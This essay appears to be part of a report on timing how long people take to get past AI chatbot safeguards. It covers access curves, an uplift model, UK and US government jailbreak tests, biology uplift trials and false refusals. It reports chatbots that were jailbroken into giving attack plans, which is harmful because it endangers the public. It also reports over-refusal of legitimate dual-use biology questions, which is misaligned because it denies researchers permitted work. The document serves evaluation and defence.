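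Whether the hours of work or the days of waiting matter more depends on the asker. Waiting is a minor problem for someone who has other things to do in the meantime, and an asker who opened three spare accounts on the same day would wait two days rather than six, if the identity checks allowed it. A student with an essay due tomorrow can't wait even two days. Testers should therefore report the two numbers separately, and the team that tests the identity checks should try opening several accounts at once.

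The test also shortens a delay that patching causes in real use. If a novice wrongdoer can use at most three answers a day, as Clymer and colleagues assume, they would need at least four days to use ten answers, even if the tester obtained all ten in an afternoon.

On a well-defended system, testers may find so few jailbreaks that the developer learns little about patching. Clymer and colleagues suggest editing each jailbreak into several variants and giving each one to a different tester, so the developer can see how long each tester's access lasts. This gives steadier results than following one person. However, a patch aimed at the original idea might well block all the variants together, so ten variants provide less evidence than ten jailbreaks discovered separately.

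The developer then combines the testers' curves into a distribution of E(r). Suppose four of five testers reach their fifth request after 4, 6, 9 and 30 hours, and the last still hasn't reached it when the test ends at 40 hours. The median is 9 hours, but the mean can't be calculated because the last tester's time is unknown. Any claim about askers who persist beyond 40 hours is an extrapolation. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing, and say a developer who tests only occasionally should extrapolate more cautiously.

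### Ten minutes on one system, seven hours on another

The UK AI Security Institute has published times, though not whole curves. It measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse on each of two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The expert needed 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on the other, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

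The two times measure different kinds of work. On the first system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public. On the second, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The comparison fairly describes what an expert faced on the day of each test, but the factor of 40 could disappear if someone published the new jailbreak, because the next expert might then get through the second system in minutes too.

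Luck also affects how long a search takes. The Institute gives one time for each system. If each time came from a single search, and the expert had the same chance of success in every minute, seven hours would be compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The ratio between the two systems' true averages could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 1,600. A ratio near 1 seems unlikely, because the Institute links the improvement to extra layers of protection that several companies had added. Still, it would take more than one search on each system to show that one is 40 times as hard to break as the other.

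In the Institute's other comparisons, results varied widely by system and topic. Among recent systems tested on biological misuse, some could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. The Institute attributes the difference mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and where it applies them. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In results from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

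Experts needed much longer to get the same model to help with biological misuse than with other harmful requests. Some companies run extra monitoring models that check only for particular dangers, and a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary customers. Protection could be uneven even within a topic, with the model answering some harmful requests without any jailbreak. The time to the first universal jailbreak doesn't reflect those gaps.

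People got through open-weight models much faster than well-defended commercial systems. Getting through commercial systems from less careful providers, or on less protected topics, took about as long as getting through open-weight models. A short time therefore doesn't show whether the developer can still fix the problem, which is possible only if the provider hosts the model.

### Discovering a method and reusing it

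The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. That is probably right, but the comparison included only experts, so it doesn't show how much longer a novice would take.

Many novices will wait for someone else to post an attack and copy it rather than develop their own. Their time to get through is that wait plus the time to find the jailbreak and make it work. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as something automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, so by their definition a novice should be able to reuse one almost as quickly as an expert. Real jailbreaks may need more adjusting, and copying one badly can make the answers less accurate.

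A tester can time discovery and reuse separately. One group starts with only the system and the internet, while another receives a written description of a working jailbreak. The tester records how long each person takes to get a first usable answer. The second test may take only minutes per person, and it's the one in which using real novices matters most. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to discover a jailbreak and a novice needs 20 minutes to follow the description. If the expert keeps the method secret, only one person has access after seven hours, but if the expert posts it, 1,000 novices can each get access with 20 minutes of work, or about 333 hours in total.

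The typical tester's time is a reasonable guide if askers work alone, but if they share what they find, everyone's access depends on whoever finds a method first. Suppose a search takes 700 hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. A hundred people searching independently would find the first jailbreak after an average of seven hours. Any popular chatbot has far more users than its developer has testers, so Clymer and colleagues want testers to continue for months after release, using jailbreaks from social media and black markets as a wrongdoer would.

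Public bounties and competitions can get more people searching, but developers often describe them by total hours. The title of Anthropic's 2025 paper on filters it calls constitutional classifiers, for example, includes "thousands of hours of red teaming" (attacking a system to test it). Such a total shows how much effort went into the test but not how long one person would need to get through.

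Suppose participants in a bounty search for a total of 2,000 hours and nobody finds a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, this would rule out an average discovery time below about 670 hours, with 95% confidence. But the total could come from 100 people working 20 hours each or four people working 500 hours each. If the method that works takes 50 hours of continuous effort to develop, the four might find it, but the 100 could not, and adding more people for 20 hours each would not help. Organisers should therefore publish how long each participant spent, including those who gave up, what feedback participants received, and when the developer patched the system. Clymer and colleagues make the related complaint that the results of large exercises are hard to connect to real decisions.

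### The US government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, put a time limit of sorts on ordinary consumer products. Its November 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes tests that GAO investigators ran on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies.

According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO used survey and web-traffic data to pick the four platforms and randomly assigned two to each of two scenarios. One scenario was a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. GAO withheld the prompts and didn't disclose which platform produced which plan.

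Safeguards activated on all four platforms, but the investigators got past them with common techniques and had a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* recounts that both platforms in the bombing scenario refused at first and later supplied the information. In the grid scenario, one platform refused to explain how to get the materials before doing so.

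The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable. All four plans included a method and a location, and three included a date or season, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the plans also had mistakes, including a date that didn't match the event it was meant for, inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers. For safety, the investigators modified some checks and left some instructions untested. They assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

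"Less than 12 hours" is only an upper limit, and GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Because the investigators relied on common techniques, the figure is closer to the time needed to reuse a known method than to discover a new one. It also isn't comparable to the UK Institute's seven hours, because the British experts were looking for a method that worked on most requests in a field, while the American investigators needed one plan from each platform.

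Four tests are too few to establish how often such attempts succeed. Even if the success rate were only 50%, all four would succeed one time in 16. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance, that the tests captured a single point in time and that nobody should use them to compare platforms. The tests do show that a person could obtain such a plan from each of these products in half a day, which refutes any claim that their safeguards made it impossible.

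Anthropic also objected that GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot, so the tests couldn't show what AI added to an ordinary internet search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope, according to IBTimes UK. Yet GAO claimed such a gain in its own summary, where it conceded that the information wasn't new but said the platforms turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The figure of hours came from the tests, but GAO would have needed a comparison group to support the figure of weeks or months.

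The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI's main complaint was that the report didn't consistently separate these. GAO pointed to further detail in its description of methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. Both can be right, but OpenAI's objection matters for a measure of effective access, because a grader should credit the system only with what it supplied. Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem by having testers submit only passages from the model's answers.

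OpenAI also ran the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses through its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO's report doesn't independently verify this. OpenAI said that three of the original responses fell short of its policies and that the new model refused the requests behind them. If those three were among the 325, fewer than 1% of those responses broke the company's rules. That low rate is little reassurance if the attacker needs only a few bad answers, and GAO counted the test as a success for the attacker.

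Replaying old requests tests whether an old method still works, but it doesn't measure how long the investigators would need with the new model, because a person who meets a refusal will try something else, as these investigators did. Measuring that would require timing people again and letting them adapt.

In a video interview described by FedScoop, GAO's Kevin Walsh recounted a similar exchange with one of the companies, which he didn't name. The company had sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts by outcome and found that about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. Walsh responded that the investigators had still got what they were after. The company was measuring how often its model blocked prompts, while Walsh was describing effective access after several hours.

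Google said that GAO had tested earlier models and that Google's safeguards had kept improving. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said the same of its own product and added that it moderates accounts according to risk. GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones. The time for Grok may therefore apply only to paying American customers, and someone with a free account might have needed longer.

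The tests also show that a ban does little to delay an asker if it comes late. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended, so on the evasion curve the suspension added no time to the first plan. It might have delayed a second plan, but GAO didn't measure that. On the two platforms in the grid scenario, information that the investigators had already seen later disappeared from the chats, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. An asker who had saved a copy would still have had the information.

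### Why every time needs a date

The results of a timed test apply to a system as it was when people tested it. GAO's investigators used Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). By the time the results came out in November, all four companies said they had strengthened their protections. The UK Institute's comparison covers systems released by October 2025, which companies have since updated or replaced.

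The time to get through can rise or fall after a test, even if the model itself stays the same. When a developer patches a jailbreak, anyone who relied on it has to find another, which takes hours rather than the minutes needed to reuse the old one. When somebody publishes a new jailbreak, the time falls back to minutes for everyone.

A rough formula captures the balance. If a jailbreak works for L days on average before a patch blocks it, and the asker then takes D days to find a replacement, the asker has a working jailbreak for

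L / (L + D)

of the time. With a patch every day and two days of searching for each replacement, that is one-third of the time. If the developer took a week to patch, it would be seven-ninths, or about 78%. The speed of patching can therefore matter as much as the difficulty of the search, and a test that stops at the first jailbreak measures only D. The formula assumes that the asker starts looking only when the old method fails. Someone who keeps a spare in reserve would do better.

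Patches can also make the testers' results unrepresentative. If the developer trains the safeguards on everything the testers try, they will take longer and longer to get through, but outsiders with different ideas may not. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer to learn from the testers only through the patching that ordinary users would also trigger. Replacing some testers from time to time would be another check. If newcomers get through much faster than the veterans, the safeguards have adapted to the veterans.

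How often to repeat the test depends on how quickly someone could do harm once the safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues give their developer a month to respond to signs of growing risk, reasoning that a novice's project may take several months. They acknowledge that a month would be far too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause serious harm within days. It would also be too slow if a single answer were enough to cause harm, because patching the model later doesn't remove an answer someone already has.

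Anyone who publishes a time should therefore give the dates of the test, the version of the safeguards, and the jailbreaks that were public at the time. Without the list of jailbreaks, a reader can't tell whether "10 minutes" means that the system was weak or that somebody had posted a working jailbreak the week before. The version matters just as much because safeguards can change, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.5 after the UK Institute got past them.

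## From effort to practical access: who gives up and what else they could use

The UK Institute's expert spent seven hours on one system. Almost any student with an essay to finish would give up before then, but a seven-hour delay would hardly matter to someone prepared to work on a project for months. To estimate how many people obtain restricted content in practice, a tester therefore needs both the access curve and some idea of how much effort askers will make before they give up.

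If W is the effort that a randomly chosen asker will spend on a request, the share of requests fulfilled is the average of F(W) over all askers. Suppose 70% of askers stop after one attempt, 20% after three and 10% after ten. System A from the first section then fulfils 23% of requests and system B fulfils 30%. If the same systems have more persistent askers, of whom 30% stop after one attempt, 30% after three and 40% after ten, A fulfils 52% and B still fulfils 30%.

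Some people who give up on a chatbot will find the content with a search engine or get it from another model, so a tester also has to ask what the refusal changed.

### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues propose an uplift model, which converts evasion times into an estimate of harm. Uplift here means the extra harm that results from releasing an assistant. They designed the model, which has seven inputs, for a novice working alone on something that could cause large-scale damage.

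| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| T | Time a novice will invest in an attempt | Experts on the threat |
| a | Expected number of attempts | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unrestricted assistant | Experts, using tests of what the assistant can do |
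| Q | Requests per day that a novice makes to an unrestricted assistant | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to fulfil r requests | The timed test of the safeguards |

The risk in any scenario is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the average chance of success:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt,

where f_T is the probability density of T. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

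The printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains p_pre where the definitions require p_none, presumably because of a misprint. Anyone who copied it would be comparing the safeguarded assistant with the unrestricted one. Safeguards only add time in this model, so the uplift could never be positive and every assistant would pass.

The safeguards enter through a shift in time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

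The novice needs r/Q days to make r requests to an unrestricted assistant. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same point, with the same chance of success, E(r) days later.

Suppose a project needs 300 requests at 10 a day, which takes 30 days, and evading the safeguards adds another 20. For simplicity, assume that the project succeeds as soon as the novice has all 300 answers, and that T follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 days. The share of novices willing to spend at least t days is then e^(−t/40), so 47% would finish with the unrestricted assistant and 29% with the safeguarded one. The safeguards stop about two in five of the novices who would otherwise have finished.

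The uplift also depends on what those people could do without an assistant. If the project would take 60 days using only the internet, 22% would finish it. The unrestricted assistant therefore adds 25 percentage points and the safeguarded one 6, so the safeguards remove about three-quarters of the uplift.

In this example, a single seven-hour search adds less than one eight-hour day and lowers the share of people who finish only slightly, from 47% to 46%. But if people who want one quick answer will spend half an hour on average, and their times follow the same kind of distribution, only about one in a million would keep going for seven hours.

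The share of novices who finish depends on how the time they would spend before giving up is distributed, not just on the average. If every novice would spend 40 days, the 20 extra days would cut the share who finish from 100% to zero. If four-fifths would spend 10 days and the rest 160, the average would still be 40 days, but 20% would finish with or without the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would estimate the distribution by surveying experts, who have few real cases to learn from. They call their overall approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is more useful than no model. That seems fair if the developer reports results for several plausible distributions.

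They also used the model to simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly appeared and that nobody could patch. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because novices still had to finish their projects. In the example above, if evasion takes equally long for every request, someone who had half the answers when the jailbreak appeared would need 15 more days instead of 25. The three-month figure depends on those settings and on the assumption that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try.

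### Testing the model's assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They admit that some are false, but say a developer can make all of them cautious, so that any error would overstate the risk. Some of the assumptions are harder to make cautious than this suggests.

In the model, nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, and an attempt is an effort that lasts longer than that. This leaves out quick harms, such as a scam message that is ready to send after one request. In the example, about 30% of novices would give up within two weeks, so they wouldn't count as having made an attempt. Of the rest, 67% would finish without safeguards and 41% with them. Experts' estimates of the number of attempts and of people's patience therefore have to cover the same group.

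The model holds the number of attempts fixed, but an assistant that makes a project look feasible could lead more people to start. Suppose that without an assistant, people would make ten attempts a year and 2.2 would succeed. With the safeguarded assistant, 2.9 of the ten would succeed, an uplift of 0.6. If the assistant also doubled the number of attempts, 5.7 would succeed and the uplift would be 3.5, more than five times as high. Safeguards with a strong reputation could instead discourage people from starting.

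Treating attempts as independent doesn't change the expected number of successes, as long as each attempt's chance of success is right. But people share jailbreaks, so one forum post can reduce E(r) for everyone in the same week. Many years could then have few successes and one year very many, which the yearly average would not show.

The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through time. A jailbreak can make the answers worse, and a threat to report users to the police may deter someone who has months to spare. Both would make the model overstate the risk. The model would understate the risk if the assistant helped someone choose a more damaging plan, because it uses the same damage per success in every scenario.

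Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that people send the safeguarded assistant the same requests in the same order, and just take longer. A sensible person would skip the requests for which the safeguards are hardest to evade and find those answers elsewhere. If there were only 50 such requests among the 300, and each answer took two hours to look up, the searching would add 12.5 eight-hour days. About 35% of people would then finish, compared with 29% of those who insisted on evading the safeguards.

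The same assumption can produce implausible results. If evasion added 40 days, the formula would put the share who finish at 17%, below the 22% who would finish with no assistant at all. People who knew this would ignore the assistant, so a cautious developer should never let p_post fall below p_none. Real people may do worse than they would have without the assistant, since they can't tell in advance how long evasion will take. Someone who wasted ten days on failed jailbreaks before turning to the internet would need 70 days in total, and the share who finish would again be 17%.

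The last assumption is that a novice makes a fixed number of requests per day and gains nothing from making more. At the limit of three a day mentioned earlier, 300 requests would take 100 days, and the share who finish would be 8% without safeguards and 5% with them. Overestimating the limit is the cautious choice because it makes the project shorter. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could let the limit vary during a project, though this would take more research.

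### How readers in China responded to small obstacles

Most of the evidence on when people give up comes from research on internet censorship. The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that much Chinese censorship works through friction. A determined reader can get past blocked sites, slow pages and buried search results, but most readers have other things to do and don't try.

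Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether inconvenience is all that keeps people from censored material. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and randomly assigned 1,400 students, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* puts the number at 1,800.

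Free access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information, because they didn't know it was worth looking for. When the researchers also encouraged students to look at it, the students read more and continued to do so after the encouragement stopped. The American Economic Association reports that these students became more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan on leaving China.

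The amounts of time and money involved were small. Lantern's digest of the paper reports that encouraged students spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than those who had only free access, and that 23% of the newly exposed students later paid $4.50 a month to keep their access. Still, the experiment suggests that willingness to spend effort can grow once people have seen the content, whereas the uplift model treats it as fixed.

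People who lose something they already use may look for a way around the block instead of giving up. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied China's block of Instagram in 2014. Many users got virtual private networks, which route a connection around the block. These networks also let them reach sites that had been blocked for years, including Twitter and Facebook, and some users who had shown no interest in politics began reading censored political pages.

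These findings probably transfer best to politically censored content on chatbots, where the people asking are often casual readers, much like Chen and Yang's students. People who get a bland answer about a protest may not realise that anything is missing, and so have no reason to try again. A plain refusal at least shows them there is something to look for. For this group, the first one or two attempts on the access curve matter far more than the rest. Even a high curve would not mean that many people see the content, because the curve covers only requests people actually make.

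The findings are a poor guide to people who want help with a weapon, because those people have already decided that they want the content. Using the students' behaviour to predict theirs would greatly overstate how many give up. The obstacles also differ, since a private network opens every blocked site for one monthly fee, while someone without a universal jailbreak may have to struggle with each request separately. However, trying a second chatbot takes about a minute.

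The Instagram case suggests a risk for developers too. If a company suddenly restricted something harmless and popular, some users might learn a jailbreak or install an unrestricted model to get it back, and they would then also have a way to obtain hazardous content. This is a guess by analogy, but a developer could check it by recording whether jailbreak attempts rise after a new restriction.

### Search engines and open-weight models

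Anyone who gives up on a well-defended assistant can turn to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The important question is how much worse that model is. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The four-month figure comes from a general index of test scores. The eight-month figure, which the Institute treats as an upper limit, comes from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The Institute suggests that the figures may differ because developers of open models train them harder for popular tests, or because open models cope less well with long tasks.

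On these figures, strong safeguards on the leading assistants delay access to such help by some months, until people can get similar help elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare defences. The buffer for a particular danger could be longer or shorter than the general gap. Early research suggests that developers can keep a model from learning harmful skills by leaving harmful material out of its training data, though the Institute says it is unclear how precise and effective this can be. If developers of open models did this successfully, removing the safeguards from those models would help an attacker little, and the buffer would last longer.

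The worked example shows how an open-weight alternative affects the uplift. Suppose the project takes 45 days with such a model because its answers are worse.

| Route | Days needed | Share who finish |
|---|---|---|
| Leading assistant, no safeguards | 30 | 47% |
| Open-weight model, safeguards removed | 45 | 32% |
| Leading assistant, with safeguards | 50 | 29% |
| Internet search only | 60 | 22% |

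People who know all four times and can choose freely will use the open-weight model once the leading assistant has safeguards. Only the first 15 days of evasion time affect them. Raising that time from 20 days to 200 would improve every measure of the assistant's security without changing how many people finish.

This makes the choice of baseline critical, and a developer could easily misuse it. If three companies offer equally capable, unrestricted assistants, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, since people would use the other two. Yet together the three raise the share who finish from 22% to 47%. Clymer and colleagues define their baseline as a world in which the developer's assistant is not deployed, but this doesn't specify what other companies offer. A developer should report the uplift twice, once against search alone and once against the best alternative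 available that month.

Some protections work no matter which route a person takes. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. In the model, these measures reduce the damage or the chance of success for everyone, including people who use an open-weight model, while a safeguard affects only the product that has it.

Readers often get politically censored content through alternatives to their local chatbot. If the chatbot avoids a subject, a reader might download an open-weight model from another country and run it offline. But free access to foreign news sites attracted little interest in Beijing, so few people are likely to go to that trouble unless someone gives them a reason.

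### What a comparison with search requires

To fairly compare people who have a chatbot with people who have only a search engine, researchers have to assign participants to the two groups at random and give both groups the same amount of time. They also have to keep the search group from using AI, keep graders from knowing which group each participant was in, and count the people who drop out. Two studies published in February 2026, both using biology tasks, included a search group, which the Government Accountability Office's tests did not.

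Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the more rigorous of the two studies. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet only or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks resembling the steps of making a virus, using materials chosen to be safe. Each had up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours.

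The trial shows how much work it takes to keep an internet group free of AI. Participants could use only the laptops and phones that the researchers supplied, and only during sessions. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The researchers also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read forums but not post, so that nobody could get help from an expert. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

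Only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial found no sign that chatbots helped novices finish, but with so few successes it could easily have missed an effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

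The chatbot group did better on measures of partial progress, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers chose an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

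Hong and colleagues' curves of success over time are close to what the uplift model needs for p_none and p_pre, because the study switched off the chatbots' safety classifiers. However, the curves don't provide an estimate of T. The researchers paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study, so attendance showed how long people will work for a wage. Even then, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. The researchers counted them as failures, which is right for measuring practical access but mixes the difficulty of the tasks with people's willingness to continue.

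The chatbots may have made so little difference because the work was hands-on. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the chatbots more did not do better at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices in its internal laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model. It gives no figures, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The models in Hong's trial are also well behind the best current models.

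Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with time limits of 1.5 to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with chatbots. They describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The UK Institute likewise found, as described earlier, that novices with chatbots wrote better laboratory plans.

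The study was less tightly controlled than Hong's. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 people with technical backgrounds to groups, but the other 10 alternated between working with chatbots and without. The researchers asked the search group to avoid AI summaries by using a different tab, but couldn't rule out that some people used chatbots elsewhere. Novices with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had 90 on at least some of those sets.

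In one exception, a long virology task, the group without chatbots scored 0.58 and the group with them scored 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the chatbots' advantage. Chatbots may help novices largely by finding the right source, and a comparison that supplies the source would not measure that help.

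The two studies suggest that chatbots help novices a lot with finding and combining information and much less with manual work. This weakens the uplift model's link between getting answers and succeeding. If a project needs 30 days of questions and 150 days of laboratory practice, safeguards that add 20 days to the questions lengthen that stage by two-thirds but the whole project by only about a ninth.

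### What the novices reported about safeguards

The most quoted result from Zhang and colleagues is that 89.6% of participants with chatbots had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards. The evidence for this is weak, because the figure is the share of participants who didn't mention problems with refusals or filters in their comments. Participants wrote a paragraph of comments after each task, and a language model searched the comments for such complaints. The suggested topics included moments when people felt stuck and occasions when a chatbot was unhelpful, but not safeguards.

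The automated labelling also looks unreliable. It found mentions of a chatbot refusing in the comments of 25% of participants who had chatbots and 22% of participants who had no chatbot to refuse them. The published percentages match 8 complaints among 77 cases, but the study had fewer than 77 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once.

Even if the figure is right, it has at least two possible explanations besides weak safeguards. Many of the questions came from standard tests of laboratory knowledge, and developers may never have meant the models to refuse them. Participants could also switch between several models. When the researchers ran four models on the long virology task without human help, two refused most or all of the requests. A participant who met those refusals could have moved to another model and had no difficulty to report. In that case, participants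 would have got around the safeguards by switching models, which a test of any single model would not reveal.

The researchers logged nearly all the messages that participants sent, so they could count the refusals and see whether each person then reworded the request, changed models, went back to searching or gave up. At least for paid volunteers, this would provide measured estimates of persistence to replace the expert opinion that the uplift model now uses.

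Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers deter people more than refusals do, because a determined person who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a wrong answer wastes time on it. This fits the idea that delay matters more than blocking. But the study didn't assign anyone to receive refusals or wrong answers, so it can't show which makes more people give up.

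Neither trial measured the effect of safeguards. Hong's participants used models without safety classifiers, and Zhang's trial included no unrestricted model for comparison. Separating the effect of the assistant from the effect of its safeguards would take three groups, working with search alone, a safeguarded assistant, and the same assistant without its safeguards. Participants would also need to be free to stop when they liked, and researchers would need to record when they stopped and what they tried next.

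Such a trial would have to be large. If the true success rates were 47%, 29% and 22%, as in the worked example, it would need a little over 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant reduction in success from the safeguards. To have the same chance of showing that the safeguarded assistant still provided some benefit beyond a search engine, it would need roughly 700 per group, about nine times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

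## Measuring the obstacles that legitimate users meet

Safeguards also slow down people who are entitled to the content, such as a virologist planning a vaccine. A tester can draw an access curve for them too, by giving them requests that the system should fulfil and recording how much effort each one takes. A restriction is selective if it adds much less effort for these people than for the people it targets.

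Refusal rates alone can't establish this. Suppose systems X and Y each receive 100 legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones.

| Share fulfilled | First attempt | Within 3 attempts | Within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X, legitimate requests | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| System X, harmful requests | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| System Y, legitimate requests | 80% | 82% | 83% |
| System Y, harmful requests | 10% | 40% | 80% |

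On the first attempt the systems look identical, but after ten attempts the gap between legitimate and harmful requests is 79 percentage points on X and 3 on Y. A system could end up like Y if wrongdoers learn a jailbreak while honest users rephrase the question and get refused again.

The tester can also divide the time that the safeguards add to a typical harmful task by the time they add to a typical legitimate one. If they add seven hours to the harmful task and 10 minutes to the legitimate one, the ratio is 42. A ratio near one means that everyone faces about the same delay, which mostly removes the less determined people. Suppose that delay is half an hour. If honest users would tolerate half an hour on average and wrongdoers 40 eight-hour days, and both groups follow the exponential pattern used in the uplift example, 63% of the honest users and about 0.2% of the wrongdoers give up.

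### Matched requests and lost work

A tester can write pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful, to see whether safeguards respond to the danger or only to the subject. For example, the tester might ask how a pharmacist spots a forged prescription and, separately, how to forge one.

In some fields, a legitimate user and a wrongdoer would make the same request. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) cites Anthropic as saying that work on vaccines often uses the same methods as work on harmful pathogens. If two people send the same words from similar accounts, the system has no basis for treating them differently. Leong also reports that Claude Fable 5 rejects such dual-use biology questions entirely, which would hold the legitimate researcher's curve as low as the wrongdoer's. Anthropic had described the protections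 it introduced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, as narrowly focused on certain tasks related to weapons. Even if the two models were equally good at stopping wrongdoers, they could hinder biologists to very different degrees.

Some of those obstacles wouldn't appear as refusals. Leong reports that Anthropic restricted suspicious accounts to older, less capable models. An honest researcher whom the company suspected by mistake might get as many answers as before, but worse ones.

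The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses. Even a low rate can affect many people, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of legitimate ones. The filter then blocks about 100 legitimate requests for every harmful one. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests would hide this problem, because the filter would handle 99% of them correctly.

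The tester should count only rewordings that an honest person would plausibly try, such as adding context or asking a more general question first. In a forum thread, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, an anonymous user describes starting a new session with a general question about the virus. Claude answered it, but flagged the chat again when the user asked about developing a vaccine. This is one person's unverified account, but a test could record the same sequence for hundreds of people.

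Small false refusal rates add up over a long task. If a project needs 20 answers and the system wrongly refuses 3% of requests, independently of one another, there is a 46% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. Such a refusal matters if the person can't finish the project without the missing answer. The three-group trial proposed earlier could measure how often this happens if it gave professionals realistic tasks and counted the ones they abandoned.

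### Waiting for verified access

A company can also check who people are and give approved users more access than the public. DW reports that on 9 June 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 widely available but mostly restricted Claude Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Vetting could make a restriction much more selective, because it gives the company information that the wording of a request does not.

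Legitimate users meet most of the obstacles before their first request. The tester should therefore start the clock when someone applies and stop it at the first usable answer. Suppose that of 100 researchers with a good reason for access, 50 get it after 10 days, 10 get it after 60 days, 20 are still refused after an appeal, and 20 never apply because the rules exclude them. The average wait among those approved is about 18 days, but that figure leaves out the 40 who never get access. The access curve covers all 100, reaching 50% at 10 days and levelling off at 60% after 60 days. If some applications are still pending when the study ends, the tester can use the survival methods described earlier to account for them.

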